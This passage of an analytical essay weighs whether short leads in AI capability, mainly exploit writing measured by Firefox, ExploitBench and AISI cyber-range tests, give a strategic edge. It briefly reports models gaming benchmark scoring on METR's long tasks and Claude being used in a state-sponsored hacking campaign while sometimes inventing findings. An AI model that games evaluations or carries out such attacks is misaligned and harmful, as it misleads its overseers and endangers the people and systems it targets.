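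CAISI's scale implies a much steeper rise, from 50% to 80% in under five months. The two estimates differ partly because CAISI gives each task its own difficulty, while METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. Two tasks that take people two hours may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so METR's curve is flatter than the curve for a single task would be. GPT-5's results suggest that a model often goes from failing a particular task every time to succeeding every time, while the share of such tasks it can do grows gradually. If a strategic advantage depends on one task, METR's figures will overstate how gradually success on that task rises.

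The horizons are uncertain. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 95% confidence interval on the 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. Only five of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. Metavert cites a METR finding that the model had exploited the scoring in at least 16% of apparent successes on these long tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its horizon could be either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

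The width also depends heavily on the doubling time. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the newer tasks, it is less than eight months at METR's fastest estimate, 89 days since 2024, and almost 17 months at the long-run rate of 196 days. The calculation assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. METR finds the two trends very similar, but a participant in the online discussion *METR Time Horizons* thought they had stopped moving together.

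Progress on real work may be slower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam examined figures OpenAI has published on its own staff's use of AI. He found that the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the transition on messy, practical tasks is wider than these estimates suggest. METR's own researchers have become more cautious about measurement but not about the pace of progress. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

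### A rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent counterexample to gradual progress is ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. It gives an AI simple turn-based games without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and goal by playing. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

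If the score is treated as a success rate, the odds of success rose more than 300-fold in under six months. At that pace, the rise from 10% to 90% would take at most four and a half months, shorter than the usual lag. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do. It also found an almost binary pattern, in which a model that understands a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected models to need many more moves than people even in games they solved. Understanding the rules may therefore work like the one missing step in a long chain.

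However, the rise came in more than one step, as Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30% in the foundation's July test. The score also depends on how many moves the model makes, so it is not strictly a success rate. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, so a rapid rise on them may not carry over to open-ended real-world work.

The software around the model, called a harness, mattered as much as months of progress. The foundation's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, it scored 96.7%, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

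Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, Sol had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gap. But a follower whose model scores badly may be able to recover some of the difference by writing better software, without needing more advanced chips to train a new model.

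### Two problems out of 68

A result from mathematics is even starker, though much smaller. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had resolved by August 2026. Bloom chose them as among the most interesting and apparently difficult of 652 open problems. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

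A sharp threshold would produce this pattern, but the counts are too small to establish one by themselves. If two equally able models resolved two conjectures between them, a given one of them would resolve both about a quarter of the time. With five equally able models, the same model would resolve both about a fifth of the time. A model that resolved none of the 68 could still have a true success rate of up to about 4%, which is higher than the 3% that GPT-6 Astra achieved.

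The count also depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405, which exceeded the intended budget. They had not known the model's prices in advance, so they ran its attempts with almost twice that budget and corrected for this afterwards.

Their further attempts with GPT-6 Astra provide better evidence. It resolved one of the two conjectures in six out of six attempts and the other in four out of four, always for less than $300, and luck cannot explain such consistency. The other four models tried each conjecture once and failed every time. GPT-6 Astra was almost certainly far better on these two problems than its rivals as a group, although one failure on each problem is weak evidence about any single rival.

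The same attempts show that the advantage was narrow. GPT-6 Astra resolved three more conjectures in only some of its attempts, and it resolved none of 56 others in 172 completed attempts. Its 14 successes were on only five problems, whereas they would have been spread over about a dozen if every attempt had had the same chance of success. The problems seem to have separate thresholds, some of them sharp, and a slightly better model passes only a few more. A follower would be close behind the leader on the whole set but unable to solve particular problems that the leader solves easily.

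Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for the test, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Those proofs were not produced under the test's fixed budget, so this count cannot be compared directly with the earlier two.

Some of the apparent gap between models may also come from which model people try on a problem first. In August, before its release, GPT-6 Astra solved ten other open problems in mathematics. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an observer who noted that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved at least one of the same results in their ordinary chat interfaces. People had not asked them before. In such cases the trailing model already had the ability, and people only needed to see the leader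 succeed to know the problem was worth trying.

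## Cyber offence in tests: the strongest models against those a few months behind

An attack on a computer often begins with a flaw in its software. The attacker then needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the system do what the attacker wants. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. An exploit that nearly works is usually useless, so exploit writing is one of the more likely skills to show a sharp threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test result that appeared to show such a threshold.

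### The Firefox test

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, turned flaws in the engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April, succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

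According to Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanied Mythos Preview, the model made five attempts starting from each of 50 categories of crash, or 250 in all. *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the card's chart, lists full-success rates of 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72.4% for Mythos Preview. These rates correspond to exactly 2 and 181 successes out of 250.

The odds of success rose about 325-fold between the two models. On a logistic curve, a rise from 10% to 90% at that pace would take about a month and a half. Two successes are too few to estimate Opus 4.6's true success rate precisely, but even if it were 3%, the same rise would take only two months. In the dispute over emergent abilities, giving partial credit removed many of the jumps, but here it only makes the jump smaller. If partial control counts as success, the rate rose from 15.2% to 84.0%, and the rise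 from 10% to 90% would take a little over two and a half months.

One limitation of the result is that the test left out Firefox's process sandbox and the browser's other extra defences, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The sandbox keeps an attacker who takes over the JavaScript engine away from the rest of the computer, so an exploit from the test would not have been enough to take over a real user's machine. The researchers also report that Mythos Preview once built a complete browser exploit that got through two layers of sandbox, but a success rate can't be estimated from a single case.

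Nearly all the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws, which Mythos Preview usually found whichever category of crash it started from. The 250 attempts therefore measure how reliably a model could exploit those two flaws, much more than how many flaws it could exploit. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, Mythos Preview still did best. Overall, it turned four different flaws into full exploits, while Opus 4.6 did so with one, unreliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better with the two flaws removed than it had before. Anthropic suspects that it had recognised them as promising but wasted effort on them.

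The difference between four flaws and one is much smaller than that between 181 successes and two. But for an attacker who needs only one exploit, the change in reliability matters more than the number of flaws.

A broader Anthropic test showed a similar pattern. Each model ran once at each of about 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash from each run from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. In the most severe grade, where the attacker takes control of the program, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos Preview had ten, all in fully patched software. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a low rate, but an attacker can afford many runs, since a thousand runs of a similar search on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000.

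### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test by two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, covers more software flaws and keeps the target's defences on. It tests nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the patch that repairs it, and has to attack the unpatched version. It has three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run.

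ExploitBench grades 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the flawed code to arbitrary code execution. A program checks each capability directly, so a model gets no credit for falsely claiming success. For each of four of the models tested, the table gives the number of flaws on which the model reached each stage in at least one run. The last row counts only arbitrary code execution, the higher of the two capabilities in the top tier.

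| Stage | Capabilities in the tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| Gains control inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Gains control beyond the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within weeks of Mythos Preview, triggered almost three-quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview but got beyond the sandbox on only a tenth as many. Mythos Preview was better at every stage after the first, and its advantages compounded from one stage to the next. The largest difference was at the sandbox, which Mythos Preview escaped on 60% of the flaws where it had gained control inside, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

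Other ways of running the models change the counts slightly. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of runs, in which the software prompted models that had stalled, and reports 21 flaws out of 41 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution only in OpenAI's own command-line tool, on one flaw according to Lee and Brumley's paper and on two according to Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works. Using Bugcrowd's figure, the comparison is 21 flaws against 2, or about half of the 41 against a twentieth. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the results.

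More turns would probably not have helped GPT-5.5. Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. If they had been short of turns, they would have stopped near the limit. Prompting raised GPT-5.5's count of flaws inside the sandbox from 13 to 22 but did not get it past the barrier more often.

The gap is much smaller when measured by partial credit. *ExploitBench* (2026), a post on the AppSec Adventures blog, reports that the leaderboard of 18 May gave Mythos Preview an average of 9.90 capabilities out of 16 and GPT-5.5 an average of 5.51. GPT-5.5 thus had more than half of Mythos Preview's partial credit but less than a tenth as many finished exploits.

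The gap disappears on a broader measure of cyber skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models short tasks that each test one skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in web applications. On its expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI was not behind on this measure, so a developer can fall short of a threshold without lagging in general ability.

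The transition was slower when the targets were more varied and the defences were off. ExploitGym, a test by several universities, contains 898 flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. Only a working exploit counts as a success, and the standard version switches off defences such as V8's sandbox. Cheng and colleagues report that, within a two-hour limit, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 flaws and Mythos Preview on 157. The odds of success rose about 12.5-fold in two months, an increase that took eight and a half months on CAISI's average task. At that pace, the success rate would rise from 10% to 90% in about three and a half months, but Mythos Preview's success rate was only 17%.

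### Kimi K3 and the top tier

The first official test of a Chinese model on ExploitBench came in July. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on the 16th, a little over three months after Mythos Preview, and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 an overall score of 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

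The difference was much greater at the top of the scale. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. A model can score 32% overall without any success of strategic value. The two lowest tiers contain five of the 16 capabilities, so a model that triggered every flaw but never gained control of anything would score 31%.

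Zero out of 41 does not prove that Kimi K3 cannot write such exploits. If its chance of success on each flaw is p and the trials are independent, it fails on all 41 with probability (1 − p)⁴¹. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 7%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07

The result is therefore consistent, at the 95% level, with any average success rate for Kimi K3 up to about 7%. The strongest models' rate was 49%, at least seven times as high. Kimi K3's true rate may be zero, but at 7% it would have a 77% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, which might be enough for an attacker who can choose among many targets.

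The 7% limit holds even if some flaws are much harder than others. It could be too low if successes come in clusters, for example because one way through the sandbox works for many flaws. A model that lacked only that method could close the gap very quickly by learning it.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot AI hosted it, and they call the results preliminary.

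### Attacks on simulated networks

An intruder who wants to take over an organisation needs more than one exploit. AISI therefore tests models' attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In The Last Ones, the 32-step attack used as an example above, the model has to cross a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, its later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the Kimi K3 assessment. After its first test of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

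| Model | Released in 2026 | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | April | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest American models in July | – | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

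In an earlier AISI test, GPT-5.5 completed two runs out of ten, so differences of one or two runs mean little. Kimi K3 completed one run and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed three, a gap that could easily be chance. If the two models were equally good and had four completions between them, Kimi K3 would get one or none about 29% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Kimi K3's deficit against the best American model in July, which completed seven runs. If those two models were equally good and had eight completions between them, a split at least that lopsided in the American model's favour would occur about 1% of the time.

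The average number of steps completed differs gradually between models. Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier, and a little over half as far as the strongest models of its own time. But these averages combine complete attacks with failures. Mythos Preview took 220 steps in ten runs, 96 of them in its three complete runs, so its seven failures averaged about 18 steps. The same calculation gives about 15 for Kimi K3's nine failures, close to the 16 for Opus 4.6. The models seem to have got about equally far when they failed, which suggests that there are one or more hard steps around the middle of the attack, and that a model that gets past them has a good chance of finishing.

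AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 followed the same path as Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The number of steps a model completes does not, on its own, show whether it lacks the skill for the next step or loses its way in a long task.

The results also depend on how much text a model may process. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. Newer models gain the most from extra tokens. Processing tokens takes computing power, so this could add to the disadvantage of a country short of chips, but the cost of a single attack is trivial. AISI puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model could have made about 70 attempts for the price of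 one by Opus 4.6, but it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was already below the frontier.

The Last Ones is also an easy target. Nobody defends the network, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and AISI built in a route to the goal. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

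AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint never completed it, getting stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI reported in May that the newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it. The leader went from no successes to some without releasing a new model, so comparisons by release date can miss part of such a transition.

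### The measured lag

AISI also estimated how far the best open-weight models trail on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

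The lag may be longer in related skills. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test of CAISI's own.

On typical tasks, a lag of four to seven months is a moderate handicap. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, the leader can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower can.

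Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. It is unclear how much better, because the tests had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI does not know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump of April 2026. Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matched, wrote two exploits in the Firefox test, where Mythos Preview wrote 181. In June the best open-weight model was only four months behind on AISI's short tasks, but the whole jump took place within those four months.

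### Did the gap last?

GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, arrived in August with much better results. Z.ai had it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company considered it capable enough to delay the release of the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own page for the model, gives these scores:

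| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit (exploits) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

If these figures are right, the follower had caught up with the leaders at reproducing known flaws and, with defences off, was writing about half as many exploits as they were. Its 105 exploits, on a version of ExploitGym with 869 flaws, were two-thirds of Mythos Preview's 157 and seven times Opus 4.6's 15. On that test, it was four to six months behind. The comparison is approximate because the two tests were not identical and Z.ai adjusted its time limits for each model's speed.

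GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench is harder to interpret, because Z.ai gives no count for the top tier. The three lower tiers contain nine of the 16 capabilities, so a model could score up to 56% without getting beyond the sandbox. To reach 54.4% that way, it would need nearly every lower-tier capability on every flaw. Even Mythos Preview, by its counts in the table above, could have earned at most 51% from the lower tiers. GLM-5.3 therefore very probably escaped the sandbox on some flaws. It is unknown whether it then achieved arbitrary code execution on any of them.

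The scoring rule may also have raised the model's score, because Z.ai gave credit for a capability if the model demonstrated it in any of three runs. According to Epoch AI, the main score on the public leaderboard is an average over runs. An average is lower whenever a model's success varies from run to run.

Neither AISI nor CAISI seems to have published a top-tier count for GLM-5.3 by early December. The nearest independent check is Barry's estimate of a six to seven month lag, based on GLM-5.3's results. Counting back from August, this puts the model level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures suggest a slightly shorter lag, but Z.ai has an interest in reporting one.

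Z.ai's page also shows how quickly a follower can improve. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. The odds of success on ExploitGym rose fourfold in about two months. A developer kept from training larger base models by a chip shortage may still be able to cross some thresholds through further training.

Meanwhile, the strongest models improved. In September Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test. AISI built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route to the goal.

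GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, although AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to manage it. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than five months after GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than April's GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median time and cost fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

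Zero Energy was still easier than a well-guarded network. It had automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had to turn off a standard Windows defence for technical reasons. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These weaknesses made the test easier for every model, so they do not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but they may have changed which model generation succeeded first.

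AISI had tried only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy by then, so nobody knows how a Chinese model would do. On some other simulated networks, the gap between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models was small. In tests by the company Vals, covered in The Geek's Russian report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, while Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced model for cyber work, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model.

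### How long the leader was alone

The next table shows how soon others matched what Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

| What Mythos Preview did | OpenAI | Chinese open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Completed The Last Ones at least once | Within weeks (GPT-5.5) | Just over three months (Kimi K3) |
| Wrote 157 exploits on ExploitGym | By August (GPT-5.6 Sol, 216) | Not by August (GLM-5.3, 105) |
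| Achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of ExploitBench's flaws | Probably by August, judging by GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score | Not with Kimi K3 in July; unknown for GLM-5.3 |

The sharpest transitions were in finished exploits against defended software and in complete attacks on Zero Energy. Success rose more gradually in reproducing known flaws, in short cyber tasks and in the number of steps completed on a weak network, and on these measures the follower was a few months behind or already level. The Last Ones falls between these two groups. Its best completion rate rose from 3 in 10 in April to 7 in 10 in July, which implies a transition lasting about nine months, though this estimate is very loose because each model had ten runs.

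No result shows a Chinese developer shut out for as long as a year. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months, between November 2026 and May 2027. If models cross a sharp cyber threshold in 1.5 months, going from rare to routine success, and the follower lags by four to seven months, then for 2.5 to 5.5 months the leader succeeds routinely while the follower rarely does.

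## Whether a few months' lead in cyber offence can be turned into strategic advantage

Anthropic's *2028* considers what would have happened if a Chinese developer had built a model as capable as Mythos Preview before any American developer did. The Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks without human help, and could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure further. If American developers had then trailed by as much as Chinese developers do now, Beijing might have had this ability to itself for about 2.5 to 5.5 months.

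Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, drawing on New York Times reporting, recounts that Chinese hackers had already broken into American communications and infrastructure networks in the attacks known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. A Chinese lead would therefore have enlarged an advantage that Beijing gained without frontier AI. The lead's strategic importance would have depended on how much more access China could gain from a few months of better tools, and on what a government can do with such access.

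### The comparison with the atomic bomb

An article in War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, compares Mythos Preview with the atomic bomb. Its author argues that nuclear weapons let a state coerce others without first defeating them in battle, and that Mythos Preview would give nearly anyone a similar power. Within 24 hours, the model found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on high-security servers. The exploit gives an attacker with no password full control of the machine. The author adds that an attacker needs only one usable flaw in a target, while the defender has to find and repair them all, and procurement rules and update schedules determine how quickly that happens.

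The author believes that Mythos Preview has made the usual objections obsolete, including that cyber capabilities rarely have decisive political effects. But the evidence concerns how fast the model finds and exploits flaws, and does not show that a government would make large concessions to stop the resulting attacks. The author also expects the ability to spread, citing Anthropic's estimate that others will match the model within six to 18 months and calling the upper figure optimistic. If it spread that fast, more groups would carry out more attacks, which is a different danger from lasting dominance by one state.

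A state that demonstrates an exploit shows its victim what to repair, so it may have to choose between making a credible threat and keeping a weapon that still works. The United States did not face this choice with the atomic bomb, because demonstrating one bomb would not make the next less effective.

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, and Michael Sulmeyer, who ran cyber policy at the Pentagon, discussed the same comparison more cautiously in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. Sulmeyer thought a state with sole use of such a model would enjoy "pretty open season" until defenders learned of the flaws. He described success in cyberspace as a race between attackers exploiting a flaw and defenders who must find it, fix it and distribute the fix.

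Sulmeyer thought Mythos could give Ukraine the advantage over a Russia without it, but his account of the war suggests the advantage would be limited. The war opened with a hack of the satellite company Viasat, and the attackers did not build on it. Both sides have probably broken into many of each other's networks since then, but disruptive or destructive cyberattacks have been far less common than electronic warfare, such as jamming. If neither side has gained much on the battlefield from its existing intrusions, a model that produces more of them may not change the war much.

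Buchanan would expect a state with Mythos to use it quietly, to gather intelligence and to plant hidden access in an enemy's networks before a conflict. In his view, cyber operations have always been useful mainly for slowly collecting information and shaping the environment, and only occasionally for causing a dramatic blackout.

### From a software flaw to a political result

To get a political or military result from a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw, build an exploit, enter the target's network, stay there unnoticed and use the access.

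The size of Mythos Preview's lead at finding flaws is disputed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) rejects the widespread belief that it does this better than other models. Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

The Firefox test and ExploitBench showed a much clearer lead in building exploits. A 2017 study cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) found that human specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

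A stronger model matters most against networks that have already fixed basic weaknesses, because an older model is often good enough to enter the others. In 2025 a group that Anthropic identified as sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points. The group got into only a small number of its targets, and the operators had to check Claude's findings because it sometimes invented them. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI-run campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software.

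There is little evidence that a stronger model is better at staying hidden. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026, just before Mythos Preview, that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI's simulated networks could not show whether this had changed, because nobody was defending them. A state that used its new model to break into hundreds of networks would give the defenders of each one a chance to notice, and one discovery could expose the method used in all the others.

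The last step, turning a successful intrusion into strategic advantage, depends least on the AI model. Stolen documents help a government only if its officials can use them in time. A power cut helps an invading army if the troops move during the outage. To arrange that, the attacker has to know how particular equipment works and coordinate the sabotage with forces that took years to build. Writing exploits overnight instead of in three weeks does little to shorten this work. A government that hopes to extract concessions must also consider that the victim may retaliate by other means.

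### Access that outlasts the lead

A short lead can still matter because patching a vulnerability does not remove an intruder who has already used it. By then the intruder may have stolen passwords or created accounts that make the original exploit unnecessary. A follower that catches up in AI therefore still has to search its own networks for whatever the leader left there, whereas the Soviet bomb test ended the American nuclear monopoly at once.

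Pre-positioning also makes the time limit easier to meet, because the leader only has to break into the chosen networks before the follower catches up. It can use the access in a crisis years later. If success at writing exploits takes 1.5 months to go from rare to routine, and breaking in takes another two, the leader needs 3.5 months, which is less than the shortest estimate of the cyber lag (four months).

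The later value of the access depends on how quickly defenders find it. If they removed a tenth of the remaining intrusions every month, the leader would still have 53% of them after six months and 28% after a year. Some operations last for years. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group that ran scanning and intrusion campaigns from May 2018 until June 2026. Its clients included China's security ministry and army, and its intrusions reached laboratories of the US Department of Energy. The group built its scanning platform years before AI agents could do such work. The US Justice Department seized the group's internet domains in August.

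A lead of a few months could plausibly bring a large and lasting gain in intelligence collection, and some ability to disrupt a rival at the start of a war. That would be a serious advantage but well short of a decisive one, because the leader cannot be sure that any particular access to the rival's networks will still work when it is needed, and the rival probably has hidden access of its own.

### Project Glasswing

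A leader can also use a few months' lead to repair its own software. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other organisations to help them secure critical software. According to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in April than in all of 2025.

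Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were high or critical, which implies about 3,900 in all. By 22 May, Anthropic had told developers about 530 of these flaws and they had patched 75, which is 14% of the flaws they had been told about and about 2% of the estimated total. Some developers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

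Anthropic says repairs take two weeks on average. If that average covers only finished repairs, the true figure is higher, because the slowest repairs are not yet included. Schneier calls the data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic's report had already explained that the company follows the industry convention of publishing details 90 days after a flaw is discovered, or about 45 days after it is patched. Many repairs were not yet due in May, so the low number of finished repairs is weak evidence that the project was failing. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

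A patch protects only the organisations that install it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests this skill. A strong model therefore shortens the time slow organisations have to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw.

Many organisations are slow to install security updates. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software with too few security staff because they do not expect anyone to attack them. In a British government survey that they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* summarises official advice that delays are a particular risk for operational systems with long update cycles. Hospitals and water utilities, which an enemy might want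 to disrupt, often cannot afford the staff to patch quickly.

### When more investment favours the defender

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in 2019 that as both sides invest more, the added investment can favour the attacker at first and then the defender. As Murphy and Stone explain, the attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed. When both sides search little, the defender has probably missed whatever the attacker finds. But a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, and a defender who searches hard enough can find nearly all of them.

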